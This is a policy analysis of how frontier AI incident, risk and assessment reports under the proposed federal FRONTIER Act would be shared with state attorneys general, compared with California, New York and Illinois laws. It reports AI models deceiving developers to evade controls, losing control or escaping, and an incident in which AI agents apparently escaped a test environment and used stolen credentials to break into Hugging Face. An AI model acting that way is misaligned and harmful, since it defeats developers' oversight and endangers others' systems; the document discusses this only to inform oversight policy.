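# Sharing federally collected frontier AI reports with state governments

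## What AI developers report, and to which government

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models. American lawmakers define them as companies that have trained, or begun to train, such a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (single arithmetic steps, such as an addition or a multiplication). California, New York and Illinois have laws requiring these companies to report to state offices on the dangers of their models. Congress is considering a bill that would send similar reports to one federal office. States could then read the federal filings and stop collecting their own reports, or they could continue collecting them. The federal government could also keep its reports to itself. No federal statute known to be in force on 4 December 2026 settles what the states should receive.

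The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), the US House bill at the center of the debate, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive the reports. One of its two authors is now rewriting it.

### Why governments want the reports

Training a large model takes months, and for most of that time only the company's staff know how big the model will be, where the chips are and what early tests have shown. A government that waits for the release learns these things late, if at all. Computing power is a convenient trigger for a reporting requirement because a company can estimate it in advance, whereas it can only find out what a model can do by testing it once it exists.

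The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, explained the federal reasons for collecting the reports in a proposed rule published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. The bureau wanted to know how many American companies were building advanced models or had the hardware to build them. It also wanted to know whether the models were reliable enough for military equipment, where an accident could kill someone, and whether a hostile actor could disable or manipulate them. It sought the results of developers' own tests for dangerous abilities, including helping with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and self-replication. In its public announcement, the bureau said that one purpose of the collection was also to limit misuse by foreign adversaries.

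The bureau's reasons had to concern national defense because it was relying on a statute about defense production. State officials, who don't decide which models go into weapons, are more likely to worry about a stolen model or a cyberattack on a hospital in their state. Prompt notice of an incident is presumably more useful to them than a count of chips.

### The documents at issue

A training-run report is a developer's confidential statement to government about the computing power, hardware, security and test results of a large training run. A computing-cluster report covers who has a cluster of machines, where it is and how fast the machines run together. A company that rents out computing power and trains nothing could have to file a cluster report but not a training-run report.

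Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to file an incident report after any unauthorized access to a model's weights, or any alteration or theft of them. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does, so copying them in effect copies the model. The developer would also have to report a loss of control over a model, and harm that results when a catastrophic risk comes true. Finally, it would have to report a model using deception to get around the developer's controls, if this materially raises the catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior.

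The bill defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve weapons assistance that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. Large developers would send the Under Secretary regular summaries of such risks from their internal use of their own models, which could include models the public has never heard of.

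The bill provides for two kinds of outside assessment. An auditor checks whether the developer follows its own published safety framework. An independent verification organization (IVO), a federally licensed private assessor, goes further and judges whether the framework and the developer's practices are good enough. The IVO would see unredacted records and could interview staff, so its reports are likely to be the most revealing documents in the scheme.

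The table shows who would file each document and when. The terms for training runs and clusters come from the 2024 proposal in the Federal Register, and the rest come from the bill before the US House of Representatives.

| Document | Who files it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Training-run report | Any US company or person with a run above the computing threshold, under way or planned | Quarterly notice, then answers to questions |
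| Computing-cluster report | Any US company or person acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster above the speed threshold | Quarterly notice, then answers to questions |
| Incident report | Any frontier developer | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
| Summary of catastrophic risk | Large developers: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule |
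| Audit report | Large developers, through an outside auditor | Yearly |
| IVO assessment | The IVO, for very large developers: over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | At least every six months |

Developers would also publish their safety frameworks and a transparency report on each new model they deploy. Access to these documents is not in dispute because anyone, including state officials, can read them on the developer's website, though the developer may redact them.

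### The 2024 attempt at training-run reports

The federal government has once come close to requiring regular reports on AI training runs. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies developing powerful "dual-use" models, those that could pose serious risks to security or public health. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President demand information from companies, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Commerce began on 26 January 2024 with a single mandatory survey of the companies it had identified. The rule it proposed that September would have made the collection permanent.

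According to the text in the Federal Register, the reporting duty would have applied to any training run of more than 10^26 operations, and to any computing cluster with internal networking faster than 300 gigabits a second and a theoretical maximum speed above 10^20 operations a second. The order set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and Commerce left those models to a separate survey. The bureau thought that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds at the time, and it expected them to spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on reporting.

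Reporting would have gone in two steps. On 15 January, April, July and October a company would email the bureau to say whether it was carrying out any such activity or planned to within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover:

- current and planned training, with the physical and cyber protections around it;
- who owned and possessed the model weights, and how they were protected;
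- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done about them;
- other information on safety, reliability or national security.

A company had to correct an incomplete answer within 14 days. If its large-scale activity had stopped, it would still have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before the bureau let it stop reporting. The bureau promised to treat everything it received as confidential under the Defense Production Act.

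None of this took effect. The comment period ended on 11 October 2024, and President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). The revocation removed the instruction to use the Defense Production Act to require these reports, but it left the Act itself unchanged, since an executive order cannot repeal a statute. In April 2026 AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, still listed the US Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as proposed.

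No federal rule appears to require AI developers to report training runs today. The closest alternative is a voluntary framework, set up by a White House order in June 2026, for certain developers to share models with the government before release for national security and cybersecurity assessment, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A state that wanted to read federal training-run reports would therefore have only whatever Commerce kept from its 2024 survey.

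### The state laws and the bills in Congress

The three state laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. They use the same 10^26 threshold for a frontier model, and the Future of Privacy Forum found that they share most of their structure, including published safety frameworks, transparency reports and confidential incident reports. Their deadlines and penalties differ. The laws also make the federal debate more contentious, because Congress can preempt them, meaning override them with federal law.

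In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would give developers 15 days to report an incident to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, or 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. It would also preempt state laws, but more narrowly than the moratorium. For three years states could not enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, though they could still regulate what happens after a model is deployed.

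The FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July. It shortened the general deadline for incident reports to 72 hours, and its preemption clause no longer expires. The clause bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. State attorneys general may opt in to receive some of the federal reports. A state that could not create its own reporting duties would depend on what the federal office passed on.

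Trahan released an outline of her rewrite on 19 November. The new version would instead preempt only state AI laws that are less stringent than the federal one, according to Politico's account, as relayed by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. If the account is right, states with stricter laws would keep them, and the federal reports would add to what those states collect.

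The November elections make her version more likely to get a hearing. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, and they take control of both chambers in January 2027. Bills that have not become law lapse when the present Congress ends that month, so H.R. 9925 would have to be reintroduced under a new number. Democrats also gained attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, according to Lau and colleagues, and those offices could opt in to receive reports under the bill as it stands. House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that plans to help write AI legislation, though it has not taken over the reporting question.

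### The law on who may see a report

The federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency, which must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. FOIA does not apply to state and local bodies, whose records are covered by each state's own public-records law, with its own exceptions. A report held by both a federal agency and a state office can therefore fall under two different laws.

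Much of what a developer would report is confidential business information, which is commercial or technical information, including trade secrets, that a company keeps private. Federal and state laws both protect such information to some degree.

Classified information is marked by the federal government as damaging to national security if released. Only people with a clearance and a need to know may see it. A company's report does not become classified merely because its contents are sensitive. People do not need a clearance to handle controlled unclassified information, but law or federal policy still requires officials to protect it.

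### An invented report

To see how these rules differ, suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so the run takes 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days. It passes the 10^26 threshold on the 29th day.

If the Commerce proposal had taken effect, the developer could not have waited for the 29th day. It would have had to include a run due to start on 1 September in its 15 April notice, which covers plans up to 15 October. The cluster would also have counted if each chip has a rated maximum above 10^15 operations a second, two and a half times what it sustains here. The cluster's sustained speed is below the threshold of 10^20 operations a second, but the proposal used theoretical maximum speed, which chips seldom reach in training.

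After the run and the tests, the developer files a report with four fields:

1. the total computing power, 3 × 10^26 operations;
2. the site and layout of the cluster;
3. who holds the model weights and how they are guarded;
4. the results of tests for biological and cyber dangers.

The fields are sensitive in different ways. A competitor could use the computing total to estimate what the model cost. The site's address is probably already known in the county that issued the building permit, but the layout would help a saboteur, and a description of the guards and locks around the weights would help a thief. Of the four fields, federal officials would be most likely to want to classify the test results, which might show that the model gives real help with a weapon.

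The federal government would not receive all four fields under the present bill either. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to describe in their published frameworks how they secure model weights, and to disclose the results of risk assessments in their transparency reports. These disclosures partly cover the third and fourth fields. No clause requires a developer to report a run's total computing power or the location of its cluster.

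## One federal filing that states may read

A single filing lets a developer meet both federal and state reporting duties by sending one report to one office. State access is a state official's legal right to receive a report filed with a federal agency. With both in place, developers fill in one form with one deadline and one set of definitions, while states still learn of the reported dangers and can sue developers.

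A single federal filing would help most in the days after an incident. When someone steals a model's weights, the engineers who can explain what happened are probably also trying to contain the damage. Once all three state laws apply, the developer will have 72 hours to tell New York and Illinois and 15 days to tell California, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Its lawyers will have to check the facts against each state's definition of an incident, whereas a single filing would require them to check against only one. Officials could also compare incidents more easily if developers reported them all under the same definition.

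States without a frontier AI law stand to gain the most from access to federal reports. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a failed attempt to pass such a law in Utah. HB 286, a bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required the largest developers to report safety incidents to a state AI office within 15 days. The White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed," and the bill died in the Senate. If a federal law gave states access, Utah's attorney general could read incident reports without a new state law.

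Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office makes the fullest argument for state access in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), written for the June discussion draft. It calls the approach "cooperative federalism" and compares it to the federal laws on children's online privacy and clean air, which states help to enforce. There would be one standard and several enforcers, "so the federal government isn't a single point of failure." This is a good reason to give states access, because a Commerce Department that was short of staff or friendly to the industry might overlook a violation, and a state attorney general who had read the same report could still sue.

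Congressman Jay Obernolte puts more weight on uniformity. His office presented the FRONTIER Act as a way "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations" and give developers clear rules. The two sponsors also argued that uniformity would benefit the public. "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough," they wrote in a June article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

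Outside supporters have mostly praised other parts of the bill. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements published by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation welcomed "a coherent federal standard," and several others praised the independent assessments, but none of them mentioned giving states the reports. Some opponents of broad preemption accept part of the argument. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. At the same event, Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, said that a strong enough federal law could set a common standard.

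### What an attorney general would receive

The bill before the US House of Representatives would require a developer to report a critical safety incident, such as an outsider copying a model's weights, to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning of it. The report would have to give the date, explain why the event counts as a critical safety incident and state whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The Under Secretary could require more by regulation, and the developer could amend the report later. Members of the public could submit reports through the same channel.

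If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction, which could be a state police force. The 72-hour duty applies "except as provided in" the 24-hour clause, so a developer might argue that it has to report these incidents only to law enforcement. Neither the Under Secretary nor the attorneys general would then learn of them through the reporting system. The sponsors are very unlikely to have intended this, and a short amendment would fix it.

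Large developers would also send the Under Secretary their quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. A state attorney general could opt in under section 4(i) to receive these summaries and the incident reports, along with the reports from the public. The quarterly summaries may be the most valuable part for a state, because a developer does not have to publish a transparency report on a model it never deploys.

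A separate opt-in, in section 5(k), entitles an attorney general to the IVOs' regular assessments of very large developers. It also covers supplemental reports, which an IVO must submit within seven days of deciding that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, and referrals, in which an IVO asks the authorities to act on a violation. Developers would also send opted-in attorneys general their yearly audits, but only in the redacted version they must publish anyway.

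Both opt-ins depend on the Under Secretary. Attorneys general may opt in "pursuant to the regulations" on the procedure, but the bill provides only that the Under Secretary "may" write those regulations, while the Under Secretary "shall" write the rules on safety frameworks, IVO licensing and model modifications within 180 days. An Under Secretary who disliked sharing reports could put off the opt-in rules indefinitely. The bill also sets no deadline for passing on a report after it arrives.

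Access is also limited to attorneys general. An emergency agency or a state AI office, such as the one that would have received reports under Utah's HB 286, would have to ask the state's attorney general for a copy. No clause settles whether the attorney general may share it.

### What the opt-in leaves out

The Under Secretary would hold a good deal of material that the opt-ins do not cover:

- **Unredacted copies of published documents.** A developer may black out parts of its framework, transparency reports and audits to protect trade secrets, its security or public safety. It sends the full text only to the Under Secretary.
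- **Reports on confidential deployments.** If a developer supplies a model under a confidentiality agreement for security reasons, it can delay publishing the transparency report until it deploys the model openly. The Under Secretary gets the report at once.
- **Post-assessment reports.** Within 30 days of receiving an IVO's assessment, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion on whether the planned corrections are adequate.
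- **Extra assessments.** The Under Secretary can order one after an incident. Section 5(k) refers only to the regular and supplemental kinds, so a state's right to these is doubtful.
- **Ownership statements.** Large developers must register with the Under Secretary and identify their main owners.
- **Provisional emergency orders.** The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model for up to 45 days before issuing a final order. The Secretary must tell Congress within three days but does not have to tell the states, and must publish only final orders, renewals and rescissions.

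The gap on confidential deployments could matter a great deal to a state, because a power company there might be using a new model under a confidential agreement without the state's attorney general knowing that the model exists. Omitting post-assessment reports is odd, because the state could learn that an IVO had found a weakness but never learn whether the IVO thought the developer's remedy would work.

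### Full or redacted assessments

An IVO's assessment could be the most useful document for a state, but the bill is unclear about which version the state would get. Section 5(k) lets state attorneys general receive the reports that IVOs submit to the Under Secretary, which are complete. However, section 5(j)(1)(B) requires the developer to send opted-in attorneys general a redacted copy, and section 5(n) gives only the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General access to the unredacted report and its supporting materials.

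Section 5(k) seems to give state attorneys general access to more than the redacted copy. If it were only a way to sign up for that copy, it would give them almost nothing, since the developer must also post the copy on its website. Another clause lets the Under Secretary write rules for the "secure transmission" of reports to the states, which a public document would not need. The supplemental reports also support the broader reading, because the bill has no procedure for redacting them.

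Section 5(n) is the best evidence for the narrower reading. If Congress had wanted states to see everything, it could have added them to the list in that section. But section 5(n) also lets the listed officials demand supporting materials, and Congress might reasonably reserve that power for federal officials while still sending states the report itself. The text seems to favor giving states full copies, but not strongly enough to stop an Under Secretary from issuing rules that provide only redacted ones.

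An attorney general who thinks a redaction goes too far can ask the Under Secretary to review it. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to decide whether the redaction was justified, and may examine the unredacted report in private. The bill does not specify what happens if the redaction was unjustified. This procedure applies only to IVO assessments, so a state would have no similar way to challenge redactions in a framework, a transparency report or a yearly audit.

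### The power to sue

Opting in would also let an attorney general sue to enforce the Act, which they could not otherwise do. They could seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation, and an injunction ordering the developer to comply. A developer that filed an incident report ten days late might owe $10 million. An attorney general would need both opt-ins to enforce both the reporting duties and the duties concerning IVOs.

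The penalties may not improve on those in state law. The Future of Privacy Forum compared the state laws with the June draft, which had the same daily maximum. It found that New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for a repeat violation, and that no state clearly limits a continuing violation to one penalty a day.

The federal government would keep control of the litigation. Before suing, a state attorney general would normally have to send the US Attorney General a copy of the complaint, and the US Attorney General could join the case. If the federal government had already sued the developer over the same violations, the state could not sue. If the federal government sued later, the state's case would stop, and the bill expressly lets it resume only if the federal case is dismissed without a ruling on the merits.

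The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* pointed out this problem in the June draft, under which a federal suit could freeze a state's suit immediately. The July bill kept the rule, which weakens Trahan's argument about a single point of failure. State enforcement would be a good remedy for federal neglect, because a state could sue while Washington did nothing, but an administration that wanted to protect a developer could file its own suit, hold up the state's and settle for a small sum.

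### What states would give up

In return for access, states would lose most of their power to collect such information themselves. The disclosures covered by section 9, which bars "new substantive obligations," include test results and information about a model's training or capabilities that relates to catastrophic risk.

The word "new" is ambiguous. It could refer to duties that a state adopts after the federal law passes, in which case the existing laws of California, New York and Illinois would survive, or to any duty beyond those in the federal law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) lists the three state laws as examples of what the clause is "aimed at," so the sponsors evidently meant to displace them. But a court might give more weight to the text than to a summary, and if it preserved the state laws, developers would still have to file separately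 with each state.

Section 9 also protects every company that builds or owns an AI model, but only frontier developers have to report to the federal government. If a company trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold, a state could not demand an incident report from it, and the federal office would not receive one to share. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

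States could still apply general laws that do not single out AI developers, regulate companies that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. An attorney general investigating fraud could presumably still demand documents from a developer under an ordinary consumer protection law. Such demands help when the state already suspects something, but they are a poor substitute for routine reports.

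Section 9 has no delayed start, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the incident reporting channel, and developers would have a year to publish frameworks. For several months, states might be unable to enforce their own reporting laws and have no federal reports to read. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

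### What a state would see of the invented report

The four fields in the invented report are the computing total, the cluster's site and layout, the protection of the weights, and the test results. The FRONTIER Act requires no periodic training-run report, so no state could receive all four together. Section 9 would probably stop a state from asking for them as part of its own monitoring of catastrophic risk.

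The state would not get the computing total. It could infer from the developer's status that some model had passed 10^26 operations, but not whether the run was three or thirty times that size. The opt-in would not give the state the cluster's site or layout either. A registration statement lists the addresses of a developer's offices but not its data centers. The state where the cluster stands would know the site from permits, while other states would have to rely on the press.

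A state would see more about the weights. The published framework must explain how a large developer protects them, subject to redaction, and an IVO might criticize that protection in an assessment. If someone stole the finished weights, the state would receive the incident report. A theft early in the training run might not have to be reported, because the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and the developer would have used only 6.9 × 10^25 by the twentieth day.

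A state is more likely to see the test results than any other field, though perhaps late and incomplete. They belong in the transparency report, which the developer publishes when it deploys the model and may redact. If the developer kept the model for its own use, the state would have to rely on the quarterly summary of internal risks. Through the opt-in, a state would learn something about how dangerous the model is, but almost nothing about how or where the developer made it.

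### How much filing a single form would save

The best available measure of the burden comes from the Commerce Department, which estimated that its 2024 proposal on training runs and clusters would cover at most 15 companies and take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. Split equally among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. At an assumed $300 an hour, it would cost each company about $100,000 a year.

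If each of the three state laws cost a developer the same amount again, the total would be $300,000 a year. A company that only just qualifies as a large developer spends about $333 million a year on AI, so the total would be less than 0.1 percent of that spending. The state laws have different requirements, so their true cost could be higher or lower, but it would have to be many times higher for such a company to notice it.

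The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, cites a far larger figure. It estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it doesn't measure the cost of sending a second incident report.

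Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group, also argues that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most, as Keith reported. That may be true of rules on chatbots or age verification, but the argument carries little weight for frontier AI reports, because a company that can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations is seldom small.

The state forms are also nearly alike. A developer could write its incident report to meet the 72-hour deadline and send the same text to California, which allows longer. Differences in definitions are a bigger problem. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the June draft, unlike the state laws, counted incidents that caused no actual harm and left out models that deceive their developers. The July bill added deception, which brought the federal definition closer to those of the states. A single filing saves less work as the definitions converge.

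The saving could grow if many more states passed their own laws, and Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah bill. Even then, a single filing would reduce the number of forms more than the number of copies, because every state attorney general could opt in. The better arguments for it are that it would relieve developers during an emergency and give states without their own laws access to the reports.

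### The June draft and the November outline

The two sponsors changed the terms offered to states between June and July, and in November Trahan proposed further changes without Obernolte. According to Trahan's office, the June draft let attorneys general opt in to "all non-public information" from the transparency, auditing and verification provisions. If that description was accurate, the July bill gave them less. DLA Piper reported that the June draft also required an IVO to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the federal and state attorneys general. The July bill sends those referrals to the Secretary of Commerce instead, and it is unclear whether states would get a copy.

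| | June draft | July bill | November outline, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Laws specifically regulating AI model development | "New substantive obligations" on developers in three areas | Laws less protective than the federal one |
| Duration | Three years | No end date | Not reported |
| What attorneys general may receive | All non-public information, according to Trahan's office | Incident reports, risk summaries and IVO assessments, possibly redacted | Not reported |
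| IVO warning of imminent catastrophe | To federal and state attorneys general | To the Secretary of Commerce | Not reported |
| Effect of a federal suit on a state suit | Freezes it | Freezes it | Not reported |

In a letter of 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the June draft's three-year freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast. Fiefia, who signed the letter, was still objecting in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI." The July bill narrowed the subjects that states must leave alone but removed the time limit, so his objection now applies with more force. The bill also removed the three-year limit on the federal reporting duties.

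Trahan's November outline would replace section 9 with "floor preemption." State laws more protective than the federal one would stand and weaker ones would be preempted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The article also raised the question of who would decide which laws are more protective. If the federal incident deadline stays at 72 hours, California's 15-day deadline looks weaker and might be preempted. New York and Illinois also have 72-hour deadlines, and published accounts differ on whether those would survive. In Politico's account, as relayed by Lau and colleagues, only less stringent laws would be preempted, so equal ones would stand. Broadband Breakfast mentions only stronger laws as surviving.

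None of these accounts mentions whether the opt-in would change. Trahan promised the full text in her 19 November announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, but it had not appeared ten days later. If the opt-in stays as it is, California might come to depend on the federal reports, while a state with a stricter law could receive both the federal reports and its own. Developers would then have to file in more than one place again, unless the state accepted the federal report as meeting its own requirement.

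## Separate filings with each state

With separate filings, a developer reports directly to an office in each state that requires a report, regardless of what it sends to the federal government. California, New York and Illinois have chosen this arrangement. Because the developer owes the report to the state, the state does not need federal permission to demand it, read it or go to court over it.

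The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, lets the state's attorney general seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to report an incident. Under the FRONTIER Act, a federal lawsuit could halt a state's lawsuit, but SB 53 has no clause that allows this. Its penalties apply only to large developers, which are those that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting their affiliates. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty if they fail to.

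Each state can also choose its own questions and deadlines. New York and Illinois require large developers to keep current filings with state agencies about their ownership and business, but California does not. Illinois also requires outside audits, while California and New York only ask developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator whose reporting bill failed this year, told a December panel that the states are "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments give Congress examples to build on, Keith reported. CSIS also thinks Congress should learn from the state laws instead of treating them as an obstacle.

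State filings would also survive many changes in federal policy. The Commerce Department's plan to collect training-run reports ended after a new president revoked the order behind it, but neither a president nor a California governor can cancel SB 53 by order. The states have some reason to worry about such changes. According to CSIS, a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026) reports that the same order directed the Federal Communications Commission to look into a federal reporting standard for AI models that would preempt state rules. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia told the commission that month that its power over local telecommunications rules did not extend to state AI laws.

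The protection is incomplete because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. A federal agency that buys a model for secret work might therefore be able to write a contract that prevents the developer from reporting an incident to California.

### The attorneys general's letter

On 24 September 2026, the attorneys general of 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress in response to an incident in July. OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. According to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI, warn of risks* (2026), the attorneys general wrote that they were "working to hold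 frontier AI labs accountable under existing state laws," but they also called federal oversight urgent.

They asked Congress for five things, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026):

- federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts;
- a uniform, government-led response to incidents, with public findings;
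- experienced people making safety decisions free of pressure to maximize profit;
- international cooperation to pace AI development;
- no preemption of state laws, and full authority for state officials to enforce federal protections.

The letter's last item is good evidence that the attorneys general want to keep their own powers, but the letter is weaker evidence that they want developers to file separately with each state. None of its five items concerns who should receive developers' reports, and a single federal filing could support a uniform response to incidents at least as well as several state filings. Still, an attorney general with full authority to enforce federal rules would need some way to learn that a developer had broken them.

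In *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026), Keith Ellison compared AI with aircraft and aspirin. The comparison is a little awkward for a defender of state authority, since federal agencies do most of the regulating of both.

An earlier letter, sent in November 2025, was more directly about state power. New York Attorney General Letitia James, who led both efforts, said then that "every state should be able to enact and enforce its own AI regulations" (Insurance Journal, 2025). The 36 signatories also called for federal and state governments to collaborate, according to a summary by the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG, 2025).

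Other defenders of the state laws would give the federal government a larger role. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, he argued that California should shape AI policy beyond its borders, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework," according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That reason would be much weaker if Congress passed a good law. Most of what frontier developers report concerns the kind of catastrophic risk that Fiefia would leave to the federal government. Fiefia's argument is stronger for children's safety and fraud, which he also wants to keep with the states.

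### What developers must file

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it briefly and plainly, and state whether it involved internal use of a model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which might be the police rather than the Office of Emergency Services.

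California defines an incident narrowly. The theft or alteration of a model's weights, unauthorized access to them, and a developer's loss of control of a model count only if death or bodily injury results. If a thief copied the weights of a company's best model and no one was hurt, the company would have to tell the federal office within 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act, but it would not have to tell the state. California's definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk and deception by a model, on much the same terms as the FRONTIER Act.

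Large developers also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. California's statute thus already provides a separate channel for such reports, although the Future of Privacy Forum described one as something the June federal draft added to the state laws.

The table compares the main duties, using SB 53 itself and the comparisons by the Future of Privacy Forum and CSIS.

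| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for an incident report | 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Ownership and business filings | Not required | Large developers, kept current | Large developers, kept current |
| Outside audit | Optional, with disclosure of any outside evaluation | Optional, with similar disclosure | Required for large developers |
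| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a later violation | $3 million for a later violation |

California's SB 53 weakens the argument that a state can ask its own questions, because it lists what the incident form must contain but gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to demand further details from a developer. New York's law includes rulemaking authority, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, which may make it easier for officials there to ask for more.

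California could also learn from an employee about an incident that the developer had failed to report. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to public safety, or about a violation of the law.

### Confidentiality and onward sharing

SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports from the California Public Records Act. The legislature reasoned that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The Office of Emergency Services must also restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

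The exemption might not cover every report a developer sends voluntarily. It applies to "a report of a critical safety incident," and a theft of weights that hurts no one does not meet California's definition of that term. If a developer reported such a theft anyway, a member of the public could argue that the exemption did not apply, and the state would have to rely on its general public-records law to keep the report private.

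The attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports and employees' reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies." They must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The clause that allows this does not mention internal-use summaries.

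The sharing provision in California's SB 53 does not mention other states. Its phrase "state agencies" most naturally means California's own agencies, so Utah could not count on receiving a copy of a report filed in California, although SB 53 does not expressly forbid sending one. If every state collected its own reports and shared them only with its own agencies, residents of states without a frontier AI law would gain little.

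The Future of Privacy Forum describes reporting channels in New York and Illinois that, like California's, are open to both developers and the public. It does not say whether reports in those two states are exempt from public-records requests, or whether officials may send them to other governments. Both points matter to a developer deciding how much to write about a security weakness, and the states' laws could differ on them despite their similar structure.

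### Letting a federal report count

SB 53 allows California to give up receiving its own incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's and whose purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. If a developer declares that it intends to follow that document, California deems the developer compliant with the state's own incident-reporting duty for as long as it does follow the document.

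Under the statute's explicit terms, the federal law does not have to require any report to California, so the state could accept a federal filing that it never sees.

Suppose the office has designated a federal law with a 72-hour deadline, and a developer has chosen to follow that law. On 1 March, the developer discovers that it lost control of a model and that someone was injured, though the danger has passed. It reports to the federal office by 4 March. Because of the designation, California may receive no report, though it would otherwise have received its own by 16 March.

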